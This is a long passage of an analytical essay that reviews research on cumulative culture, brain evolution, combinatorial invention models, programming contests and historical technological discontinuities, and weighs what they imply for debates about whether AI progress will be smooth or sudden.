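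The study used 2,083 radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in Colombia as a measure of human activity, and fitted a curve with one growth rate before a turning point and another after it. At the turning point, about 3,575 years ago, the growth rate rose roughly thirteenfold, from about 0.8% a century to about 11%. The study estimates that people began managing plants about 11,700 years ago and making pottery about 6,800 years ago, long before the turning point. Metalworking began about 3,660 years ago, and raised fields, which are planting platforms built on wet ground, about 3,470 years ago.

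This is weak evidence that crossing a threshold caused the cluster. The researchers' starting assumption placed the turning point at about 3,500 years ago, with a standard deviation of 200 years, which pulled the result towards that date. The cluster contains only two technologies, with seven dates for metalworking and four for raised fields. The 95% interval for the start of raised fields runs from 4,819 to 3,088 years ago, so they could have begun well before or well after the turning point. Metalworking may also have spread north from the Andes, where people were making gold beads about 4,000 years ago.

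The dates do not measure population either. Settlement evidence puts the main rise in Colombia's resident population at about 2,000 years ago or later. Fajardo and colleagues therefore interpret the turning point as a change in organisation, perhaps greater contact between groups, but they have no separate measure of contact. They found a change in the slope of activity over time and infer the threshold from it.

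The evidence for stability is mixed. El Niño, the recurring Pacific warming that alters rainfall in Colombia, stayed fairly steady in strength while the two technologies emerged, but varied in frequency. Most centuries in the record of strength have only one measurement, so the strength may have varied more than the record shows. After the turning point, a fall of one standard deviation in El Niño frequency in one lake record is associated with 58% less human activity, and an equal rise with only 13% more. This suggests that climate affected how active people were, but not that stability caused them to invent.

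### Experiments on group size

Experiments that vary how many people a learner can copy have produced conflicting results. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested groups of different sizes on making an arrowhead and a fishing net. Fajardo and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that population size limits cultural complexity.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes a paper-plane experiment that found the opposite. Participants could learn from one, two or four earlier participants. Flights became longer over successive generations only when participants had one person to learn from, even though participants in larger groups had access to better planes. The researchers suggest that participants with several designs to study could not keep them all in mind, which made it harder to copy selectively.

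People working alone improved about as much as those with one person to learn from. Paper planes may therefore be too easy to test Henrich's model, which concerns skills that people can hardly work out for themselves. But the experiment challenges his assumption that learners can identify and copy the best example. If extra examples confuse people, learners in a larger population may do no better, even if it has better experts.

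## How humans pulled away from other apes, and what that implies for AI

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Over the last few million years, the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size, and a human now has about 86 billion neurons, compared with a chimpanzee's 28 billion. Brain size alone does not explain what humans can do, since an African elephant has roughly 250 billion neurons.

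Humans became dominant long after they evolved large brains. They foraged for nearly all of their history and began to farm only about 12,000 years ago, so a full explanation has to cover both the growth of brains over millions of years and the growth of population and technology over thousands. Living chimpanzees are an imperfect stand-in for the ancestor they share with humans, because their line has been evolving for just as long.

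### Costly brains and two ways to fill them

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) attributes the growth in brain size to a feedback loop with culture. Its co-authors include Henrich, whose model of lost skills in Tasmania appears above. The argument starts from the drawbacks of a large brain, which needs more food, makes birth harder and takes longer to develop. These outweigh the benefits unless the animal fills its brain with useful knowledge. It can get that knowledge by working things out alone (asocial learning) or by learning from others (social learning).

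In their simulation, an animal with brain size b and knowledge a, which cannot exceed b, dies before reproducing with probability

death rate = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

The setting λ measures how much knowledge improves survival. Muthukrishna and colleagues interpret it as the richness of the environment, since in a rich environment a little knowledge brings in a lot of food. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying early. If λ is 2, the risk falls to 9% when its brain is half full of knowledge and 3% when it is full. With the same λ, an animal with a brain of size 100 is certain to die early if it has no knowledge, and still has a 14% risk if its brain is full.

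An animal that learns alone acquires, on average, a fraction ζ of what its brain can hold. One that copies acquires a fraction τ of what the other animal knows, so τ is the transmission fidelity. Copying is better on average only if

τ × the other animal's knowledge > ζ × own brain size

Suppose every animal has a brain of size 50, ζ is 0.5 and τ is 0.9. Animals that learn alone will know about 25 units each. A newborn that copies a typical parent gets 22.5 units, so it would have done better learning alone. Copying is better only if the newborn can find an animal that knows more than 27.8 units.

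A population that copies indiscriminately also loses knowledge over time. At the same fidelity, it keeps about 35% after ten generations. To make up for the errors, its members must copy individuals who know at least 11% more than average. At a fidelity of 0.99, a lead of 1% is enough. As with Henrich's critical population size, knowledge accumulates when the best individuals are far enough ahead to offset copying errors.

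The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten animals, which have tiny brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy. Genes control brain size, the tendency to copy, the tendency to copy animals other than the parent, and skill at choosing whom to copy. Each animal learns once, alone or from its parent, and may then learn again, alone or from others of its parent's generation. One in ten moves to another group. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, from 10 with none to about 210 with an average of 20 units. Each run lasts 200,000 generations, which is five to six million years at 25 to 30 years per generation.

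Muthukrishna and colleagues count culture as cumulative when an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of independently working out the group's average knowledge. Once a species reaches that stage, the growing stock of knowledge gives larger brains a net advantage. Larger brains can hold more knowledge, which supports larger groups, and larger groups have more knowledge to copy.

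### The conditions for take-off

Few simulated species reached cumulative culture. Accurate copying was the most important condition. When the researchers started with a population of copiers, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of settings once copying fidelity exceeded 0.85. When they started with animals that learned alone, which they consider more realistic, fidelity had to be close to 1.

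The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, because copying is only useful when others have learned something useful. But if they were too good at learning alone, copying rarely became established. The environment also had to be rich enough for the benefits of knowledge to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain.

The last condition was low reproductive skew, meaning that the most successful animals have only slightly more offspring than the rest. Muthukrishna and colleagues weight each animal's chance of having offspring by

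1 / (1 + e^(−φ(a − average knowledge)))

Cumulative culture was most common when φ was around 0.01. At that setting, an animal with ten units more knowledge than average has about 5% more offspring. At 0.05, it has about 24% more, and cumulative culture was significantly rarer. When there is little to copy, strong competition favours bigger brains that learn alone, because they gain knowledge fastest. The population then loses the variation it would need to switch to copying, and often dies out. Low skew (a small φ) corresponds to near-monogamy or to communities that raise young together.

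These conditions could explain why many animals learn from one another but few build on what they learn. A species that relies on individual learning has to pass through a fitness valley, a stage in which copying harms survival and reproduction more than it helps. The valley is shallower if the species already copies a lot. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that human ancestors first grew large brains in rich forests through individual learning, and that copying became an easier way to acquire knowledge when the forests thinned into savannah.

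The simulation fixes copying fidelity within each run, so the fidelity threshold comes from comparing species that copy well with species that copy badly, not from following one species as its copying improves. It therefore isn't an event in human history. The exact figures also depend on a deliberate handicap, since animals that prefer copying but do not copy anyone outside the family miss the second round of learning. The simulation supports the idea of a feedback loop that starts only under certain conditions, but it doesn't show how abruptly human abilities rose when the loop began.

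*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also found such a loop plausible in separate simulations. The loop was more likely to start when animals copied some behaviours that helped the individual and others that helped the group.

### Comparisons with living primates

Muthukrishna and colleagues checked their simulated species against correlations that other researchers had measured in living primates.

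| Correlation between | Simulated species that mainly copy | Simulated species that mainly learn alone | Living primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The top two rows fit reasonably well, although correcting for shared ancestry lowers the figure for living primates from 0.69 to 0.36. The model may also explain why brain size correlates with group size in primates but not in carnivores or hoofed mammals, which learn less from one another.

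The juvenile period fits the model badly. The positive correlations in the simulation come only from species that rely almost entirely on copying, as humans do. Among species that rely on it moderately, a group in which Muthukrishna and colleagues place chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, the correlations are −0.08 and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers note that the comparison is imperfect because the model's second round of learning is closer to adolescence, which few species have, than to childhood.

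Chimpanzees do almost as well as young children on tests of working memory and simple physical problems, but much worse on tests of imitation and other kinds of learning from others. This is consistent with the idea that the human advantage began with social learning. Chimpanzees are also inventive as individuals, and their customs differ between groups, so they seem to have some of what the model requires but lack accurate copying. However, even two-year-olds have already learned from people talking to them and showing them things, so the tests do not isolate what children are born with.

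Other theories can explain runaway brain growth. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a study of how people learn and read one another's minds in a resource-sharing game, treats Machiavellian intelligence as the main rival. On that theory, brains grew because individuals kept having to outwit one another. A correlation between brain size and group size fits either theory, since a larger group contains more people to outwit and more people to learn from. Muthukrishna and colleagues think both processes may have contributed. Competition could have sharpened the ability to guess what others were thinking, which could later have made copying more accurate.

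### Yudkowsky's last gear

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reproduces a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He compared a generally intelligent mind to a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He offered this as a reason to expect a jump in AI, separate from the possibility that AI would improve itself.

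Yudkowsky has since developed this argument. Natural selection changes a modest number of a species' genes at a time, and humans and chimpanzees still share about 95% of their DNA. Human ancestors faced selection for skills such as chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting one another. They gained nothing from an aptitude for nuclear physics, yet their descendants built reactors with much the same brains. Evolution seems unlikely to have added so many abilities separately, so they probably arose together. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to some mind designs greatly widens the range of things they can do, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

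Yudkowsky also rejects the assumption that a system with 95% of the necessary technology will have at least 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. He and Soares still relied on the comparison with chimpanzees in their 2025 supplement.

This argument is strong because it rests on something that happened. General intelligence did arise from a fairly small biological change, so explanations that require a long line of adaptations for each ability must be wrong. But the argument doesn't establish how large the step in AI would be. A genetic change that looks small after millions of years of selection may correspond to many separate advances in an AI laboratory, each with visible results. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also calls the apparent jump in the historical record misleading, because evolution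 cannot redesign a brain from scratch.

### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an influential reply in 2018, which Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, quotes at length in his 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that the comparison fails because evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. Chimpanzees are not selected for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would make them much better at these things could have gone unused for a long time.

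When circumstances changed, those skills became more useful, and evolution quickly produced the changes that supported them. Even then, it selected for only part of their benefit, because it cannot select for what will help distant descendants and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. A farmer who breeds sheep only for wool may see no change in their milk for decades, then rapid gains as soon as she starts to select for milk. The sudden improvement would be due more to her new breeding goal than to the biology of milk.

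Developers, by contrast, want useful AI at every stage. Christiano expects whatever people are optimising to improve fairly smoothly, while qualities nobody is optimising may jump. On this view, no AI will be like the chimpanzee, with nearly all the machinery and almost none of the usefulness, because developers would have put the machinery to use much earlier.

Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, since neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be general. But he thinks Christiano finds a difference between evolution and AI research and then treats smooth progress as the default, even though that difference doesn't show which curve AI progress will follow.

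*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a more technical objection. Evolution and gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, both improve a design in small steps, without a view of the full range of possible designs. If intelligence rose abruptly under such a procedure, that range probably contains cliffs, places where a slightly different design is far more capable. Aiming directly at intelligence could make a system more likely to cross a cliff, because the procedure looks for the direction of fastest improvement. A reply posted beneath the essay defends Christiano, arguing that if evolution began to select for intelligence only recently, the rise could have been fast without any cliff. It is hard to tell from the fossil record whether evolution crossed a cliff or reached a steep slope late.

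The cultural brain model weakens Christiano's premise. In most of its runs, knowledge improves survival or brings more offspring from the first generation, so selection favours knowledgeable animals throughout. Most species still never reach cumulative culture, because copying gives no net benefit until several conditions hold together. If human ancestors took off this way, a long standstill followed by a burst can happen without a change in what evolution selects for. AI developers could face a similar obstacle if a method makes systems worse until some other component is good enough. Unlike evolution, they can keep funding a method that does not work yet because they expect it to work later.

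The combination that worked for human ancestors is less likely to matter for AI. Copying was valuable to them because large brains needed disproportionately more resources and because individuals died. Suppose there are 100 facts to discover, and the resources a brain needs for learning rise with the square of the number of facts it discovers. A single brain that finds them all needs 10,000 units, while 100 brains that find one each need 100 units in total, plus whatever sharing requires. If the resources instead rise in direct proportion, as they roughly do with the size of an AI model, the total is 100 units either way, and sharing only adds to it. AI models also do not grow old, so their developers do not need to pass a model's knowledge to a successor before it dies. The advantage of copying could return if hardware limits the size of a single model, but it would be smaller than it was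 for apes.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differ less than their arguments suggest. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by Scott Alexander. Even his smoother path is extreme by ordinary standards. He expects AI that can make the world economy grow by something like 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that can make it grow by 100%.

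### Whether developers would miss a simple change

Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. The argument requires both claims, and if they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Ngo stresses that his numbers are very rough, so the 15% indicates only that he doubts the argument.

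The first claim depends on why other animals lack advanced culture. Ngo thinks the most likely explanation, at 45%, is that evolution did not select for cultural skills directly. A talent for language is useless without someone to talk to, and listeners have to worry about deception. This explanation supports Christiano's view, though Ngo notes that other cooperative behaviour has overcome similar obstacles by starting among relatives.

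He gives 40% to the possibility that cultural skills are of little use to animals whose other abilities fall below a certain level. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

1 / (1 − p)

The average is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A slight improvement in memory or attention would therefore make culture much more useful. Ngo gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general abilities already in place. Both explanations, which together account for 55% of the estimate, suggest that AI could also improve quickly once some prerequisite was good enough.

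The second claim matters more, because humans evolved, so a path from apelike ancestors to culture certainly existed. Whether AI will jump in the same way depends on whether researchers would overlook a comparable path. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it would help chimpanzees. His example of such an oversight in AI is the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. Researchers today can at least study humans, but Ngo thinks they have learned little from them about how intelligence works.

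One reply is that the historical record of discontinuities suggests oversights seldom cause sharp jumps in other technologies. Ngo doubts that this record applies to AI, partly because the computation available to researchers has been growing exponentially. If a new idea and more computation can substitute for each other, steady growth in computation smooths out the idea's effect. If they multiply each other's effect, the jump is larger the later the idea is found. For example, an idea that doubles a system's output adds 10 units when computation alone would give 10, and 1,000 when it would give 1,000. Ngo tentatively thinks that AI has moved towards the multiplying case, because researchers now use ideas mainly to exploit computation.

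Developers are also less able to aim for a particular ability than Christiano's argument implies. They do not write the detailed workings of a neural network, and they often cannot specify the ability they want, so they train on something measurable and hope that the useful ability comes with it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict text, and its wider skills followed. Training on such a proxy could resemble evolution after all, with unplanned abilities arising when they happen to help with the measured task. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same criticism, noting that researchers have mostly optimised narrow substitutes for intelligence.

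However, Ngo also gives a good reason to expect smooth growth in usefulness. An animal has to manage every part of its life or it dies, so a single missing ability can make the others worthless. A person working with an AI system can supply whatever it lacks, so a program that does three-quarters of a job is valuable from the start. This weakens the missing-gear argument for economic effects, though it is less reassuring about a system that acts without people.

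### A gain that AI may already have had

Some sceptics accept that human abilities jumped but deny that the cause can recur in AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) makes this case against the "sharp left turn", a predicted event in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields, as human abilities did.

Pope compares learning within a lifetime with the much slower process of genetic evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. In most species, he argues, everything a brain learns is lost at death. Culture allowed humans to keep some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats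 one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of evolution, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

On this account, individual brains had been improving steadily, and the sudden change came when our ancestors became able to pass on what they had learned. Pope argues that AI development has no comparable loss of learning left to fix. Developers put most of their computation into one large model, rather than training billions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. They do start each new model afresh, but they would save little by reusing the earlier work. If each model takes ten times the computation of the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one.

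He also cites evidence that ability rises predictably with scale. OpenAI forecast some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. That is six to eight triplings, whereas the human brain has little more than tripled in size since our ancestors had brains the size of apes'. But the forecasts covered only some aspects of performance, and smooth results over one range cannot rule out a threshold beyond it.

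Language models also begin with much of what humans gained from culture. Early apes lacked both a rich culture and the skills to learn from one, and there was little reason for either to develop without the other. When both began to grow, each accelerated the other. A language model has a vast library of human writing from the start of its training, and that library grows slowly compared with the models. On this view, models should absorb human culture gradually as they improve, and cannot gain it suddenly later.

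But what a system gets from a library depends on how well it can use it, just as a physicist learns more from an advanced textbook than a child does. There may be a level of understanding above which a system can tell good sources from bad, choose what to study next and combine ideas without accumulating errors. A model that reached that level could get far more out of text it had already seen. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists, and developers who use existing models to select training data may be getting the benefit gradually.

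A purely cultural account also does not explain why humans became able to sustain a complex culture and to reason about unfamiliar subjects at roughly the same time, or how individual scientists have sometimes made very large contributions. Those scientists started from the knowledge they inherited, but they did the reasoning themselves. If general reasoning was a separate gain, AI models could have absorbed most of human culture without yet having made that gain.

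Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI could speed up AI research, or systems could seek out new data that gave them useful abilities, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either process to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, and to allow more testing along the way.

### How little is known about the human transition

Pope's conclusion depends on whether he has identified the right cause. The claim that other species lose everything their members learn is too strong, since meerkats teach their young and homing pigeons improve on one another's routes. Muthukrishna and colleagues list rats, octopuses and chimpanzees among the many animals with cultural variation. If animals could already pass on some of what they learned, and doing so was as valuable as Pope suggests, it is strange that the ability evolved so little for so long.

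Ancestral apes may have been able to copy well enough but had little worth copying until some early invention made further learning worthwhile. Cooking with fire, for example, reduces the energy people spend on digestion, and symbolic language lets them store and combine ideas compactly. Culture could then have begun to evolve separately from genes, with practices spreading from person to person and improving much faster than genes could. A single invention that started this process would look more like a discontinuity than a gradual increase in copying would.

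The traits of living people cannot show what started human culture, because human genes kept evolving for perhaps 10,000 generations in an environment culture had already changed. Children are remarkably good at learning from adults, but that ability may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves mainly because people bred dogs for tameness, so their temperament is not evidence that domestication began with wolves that tame.

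Pope argues that forecasters should disregard human evolution if they understand what caused the human jump and AI lacks that cause. But they don't understand the cause well enough to do so. Someone who is 70% confident in Pope's explanation still has to allow for a 30% chance that it is wrong, and some of the alternatives are more favorable to Yudkowsky's view. Even so, those alternatives give little support to a forecast of a jump in AI, because someone who doesn't know what the final ingredient was in humans cannot tell whether AI already has it.

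## Inventions with a complete record in simulations and programming contests

Archaeologists rarely know which tools depended on which, and failed inventions leave almost no trace. Computer simulations and online programming contests record every step, so researchers can check whether dependencies between inventions produce bursts of invention. In a simulation, they can also remove something and rerun the history.

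### Circuits built from other circuits

In the lucky-leap model, the modellers decided in advance that some inventions would bring others within reach. In Arthur and Polak's *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the dependencies arise from the inventions themselves, which are logic circuits that turn inputs of 0 or 1 into outputs of 0 or 1. The simulation starts with a single component, a NAND gate, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. It also has a list of needs, such as adding or comparing two numbers.

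At each step, the program picks up to 12 existing components, wires them together at random and tests the result. It keeps a circuit that comes closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or that does the same job with fewer parts. Each circuit it keeps can be used as a component in later ones.

One chain of inventions led to a circuit that adds a pair of two-digit binary numbers, such as 11 + 01 = 100 (3 + 1 = 4). The program had already found an AND gate and a full adder, which adds three single digits. It joined them into a circuit labelled TECH-712. The AND gate works out whether the right-hand digits produce a carry, and the full adder adds the carry to the left-hand digits. TECH-712 gets the first two digits of the answer right but the last one wrong. The program kept it because it was the best attempt so far, and later added a part that corrects the last digit. Similarly, a circuit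 for adding four-digit numbers contained a full adder, a three-digit adder and a second three-digit adder that did nothing.

Random wiring alone would almost certainly never produce the largest circuits. An 8-bit adder, which adds numbers of eight binary digits, is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs. Yet when Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs to those useful for addition, the program built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder, because the program was also working towards many unrelated circuits.

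With the full adder removed from the shorter list of needs, the program had not found even the 2-bit adder after a million steps. It could still have wired up a full adder by chance, but nothing on the list would have led it to keep one, or to keep partial attempts at one. Partial attempts matter because, when the full adder was on the list, the program occasionally found the 2-bit adder first, using parts it had kept on the way to a full adder. Random functions of similar size also worked less well as intermediate needs, so a stepping stone works better if it resembles what comes after it.

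Inventions in the simulation also came slowly at first and then in bursts, although the program's ability to invent had not changed. For example, soon after the program found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs.

Part of this clustering comes from the design. The list of needs includes OR circuits with every number of inputs from 2 to 15, so a whole family of needs depended on the basic version. Once a circuit meets a need exactly, the program also moves it into a favoured pool that supplies half of all components. Arthur and Polak found that their results did not depend much on such settings, but they chose needs that build on one another in regular patterns. When they used random functions as the complicated needs instead, the program often could not meet them.

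*An -ology of technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Arthur's later book on the same theory, questions whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies, and what the theory can predict. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but the full-adder experiment is more informative. It shows that a missing intermediate need can hold up an invention for at least a million steps, even when every basic component is available.

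### Waves of obsolescence

When the program finds a better version of a circuit, it immediately replaces the old version wherever it occurs. This can leave the old version's parts unused. Suppose that circuit 124 is used only as a part of circuit 136. If the program replaces 136 with a better circuit, 124 drops out of use, and some of 124's parts may too. Similarly, the replacement of horse transport left carriage makers and blacksmiths with less work.

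Most of these waves were small and a few were much larger, roughly following a power law, in which the number of waves falls steadily as their size increases. Arthur and Polak take this as a sign of self-organised criticality, a state in which a small change occasionally sets off a very large one, as a single grain can start an avalanche on a sandpile. The evidence is only suggestive, because the simulation never had enough circuits in use for very large waves.

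In the lucky-leap model, a population that loses tools is worse off, but in the circuit simulation, old parts disappear because something better replaces them. The number of tools in use can therefore fall while abilities improve, so it should be used cautiously as a measure of progress.

### Tweaks and leaps in programming contests

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examines 47,967 entries that people wrote for 19 contests run by the software company MathWorks between 1998 and 2012. Each contest had between 63 and 202 participants and set a problem too hard to solve exactly in the time available. The score depended mainly on how well and how fast the code worked. Participants could see every entry's score and could read and copy its code, from the start in the first six contests and from the third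 day in the others.

Miu and colleagues measured how similar two entries were by the lines of code they shared:

similarity = 2 × shared lines / total lines in both entries

Two entries of 100 lines each with 90 lines in common have a similarity of 0.9. A tweak is a close variation on the current leading entry, and a leap has little in common with it. There were two or three tweaks for every leap, depending on how the researchers drew the line between the two, but among entries that took the lead there were sixteen tweaks for every leap.

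The study reports these ratios and the average gains, but not each kind's share of the total improvement, which can be estimated by multiplying the number of successes by the average gain. For every successful leap, which gained 0.0033 on average, there were sixteen successful tweaks, which together gained 16 × 0.0003 = 0.0048.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all entries | 67 to 75% | 25 to 33% |
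| Estimated chance of taking the lead | about 8% | about 1% |
| Share of entries that took the lead | 94% | 6% |
| Average gain when successful (normalised score) | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
| Estimated share of total improvement | about 60% | about 40% |

Leaps therefore made up about one in seventeen of the successes but accounted for around two-fifths of the improvement. On average, an attempted leap also contributed 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as an attempted tweak, although it usually failed and presumably took longer to write.

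These shares are rough because the gains varied so much that a few very large ones must account for much of both totals. The measure also uses absolute differences in score, where lower is better, so cutting a score from 40 to 20 counts for twenty times as much as cutting it from 2 to 1. This inflates the share of whichever kind of change came early. Among entries that took the lead, the correlation between how different an entry was and how much it gained was real but weak (0.15).

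Scores changed little between large jumps, as threshold accounts describe. On average, the best entry scored 40 times better than the first. After a leap succeeded, other participants adopted the new solution and refined it, much as a lucky leap leads to a set of related tools. Dividing credit between leaps and tweaks is therefore somewhat artificial, because many later tweaks could not have happened without the leap. Successful leaps also drew on code from about three recent entries, which suggests that people were often putting old code to new uses.

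Miu and colleagues doubt that the periods between leaps count as stasis, given how much the tweaks achieved. Most of the progress can be hard to see on a graph dominated by its largest jumps. In a 2020 follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues found that most of the gain came from participants who switched between copying and innovating, rather than from those who nearly always did one or the other.

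The contests could not produce new kinds of ability, because every entry had to perform the same task. The variety of code in use fell as participants converged on the leading solution. The contests are evidence that progress on a fixed task can come in jumps, but they do not test whether one invention makes many new tasks possible.

### Fast growth without a special event

The circuits and the contests both have identifiable breakthroughs. A long standstill followed by rapid growth can also occur without any. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that people could make next from what already exists. The space shuttle, for example, was not in the adjacent possible before rocketry. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analyse an equation based on this idea, which *Biocosmology*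 (2022) calls the TAP equation, after the theory of the adjacent possible. If M is the number of items at time t, then

M at t + 1 = M at t + α₁ × (single items) + α₂ × (pairs) + α₃ × (triples) + …

The first term after M counts new items that people make by modifying one existing item, and the rest count combinations. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on get smaller, because larger combinations are harder to find and test. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of items. Ten items form 45 pairs, while 100 items form 4,950.

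In the simplest version, each weight is α times the one before, starting from α itself, and the average number of new items per step is

new items per step = (1 + α)^M − 1

Steel and colleagues work through a case that starts with 10 items and has α = 0.01 and no losses. The table follows from their formulas.

| Items | Average step at which the total reaches this number | New items per step |
|---|---|---|
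| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 147 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 195 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 227 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 241.0 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 241.7 | about 21,000 |

The first 40 new items take 147 steps, and the last 800 in the table take fewer than 15. The same rule applies throughout, and no single item causes the acceleration. The number of items is already growing by about 1% per step in the early stretch, though this looks flat on an ordinary graph. An exponential fitted to the first 147 steps would predict about 140 items at step 241, when the model has 500. A smooth process could therefore appear to have jumped ahead of its trend by AI Impacts' method.

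Some items also have far more descendants than others, though every item in the model has the same chance of entering a combination. Arthur and Polak likewise found that a few circuits accounted for most of the use as components, and in some runs a circuit became widely used partly because it arrived before a simpler alternative. An invention may therefore have many others depending on it because it came early rather than because it was exceptional.

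Losses can turn this smooth process into one with a threshold. Steel and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with a 1% chance per step that any given item would disappear. The number of items exploded in seven runs and fell to zero in three. Once a run had about 100 items, the number soon exploded, but before that it could still either explode or fall to zero. If the chance of loss were 2%, gains and losses would balance at about 127 items. A smaller collection would tend to shrink, and a larger one to grow without limit. The model has no lasting steady state like the one Kolodny and colleagues describe, because combinations eventually multiply faster than items are lost.

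The equation predicts an infinite number of items at around step 242, so it cannot hold indefinitely. It ignores the limits that time and money place on how many combinations people can test. Steel and colleagues compare its curve with world economic output, which grew very slowly for most of the past 2,000 years and then rose sharply from about 1850, but they do not fit the equation to the data. They acknowledge that outside changes such as mass production could have produced the same curve by raising the rate of innovation, though they see those changes as products of combination too.

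### Copying, combining and new needs

Researchers explain human technology both by accurate copying, which preserves knowledge, and by combination, which creates new things from it. Winters (2020), in *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?*, includes both in one model. Simulated people solve problems by modifying, combining and passing on technologies, and Winters separately varies how much information they lose and how much they combine.

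If losses in the adjacent possible equation come from faulty copying, accurate copying matters most while people have few items, and combination drives growth once they have many. With 10 items and a 1% loss rate, people gain 0.105 items per step and lose 0.1, so doubling the loss rate turns slow growth into decline. With 200 items, they gain 6.3 and lose 2, so the stock would still grow if the loss rate doubled. In an earlier model, described in *Escaping optimization traps*, Winters (2019) found instead that individual innovation starts cumulative culture and that learning within the group helps to maintain it over long periods.

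In the 2019 model, growth without a ceiling requires people to explore new problems fast enough that they never finish optimising their solution to an old one. Arthur and Polak, by contrast, fixed the list of needs for their circuits in advance. They would have preferred needs to arise from simulated people who had found adders useful, but left this out for simplicity. *Adder*, a proposal for a different simulation of technology, lists static environments among the faults of existing models. In Winters and Charbonneau's model, needs change along with technology, and open-ended growth is possible only when the two evolve together.

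The contests have the same limitation over a much shorter period. MathWorks set each problem and ended the contest after about a week. Within a day or two, so many people had improved the leading entry that a new approach rarely beat it right away. Miu and colleagues warn that participants may neglect a promising idea if it doesn't immediately take the lead, and a week leaves little time for anyone to return to it.

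## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

AI Impacts, the group that devised the method of converting jumps into years, has done the largest search of historical records to find out how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. Its researchers collected likely cases from their own reading and from the public, to whom they offered rewards for good suggestions. They examined 38 trends (Grace gives 37 in one place) in about 21 areas.

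Ten events each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear trend. Where AI Impacts gives the size of a jump, the figure comes from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020).

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
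| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
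| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

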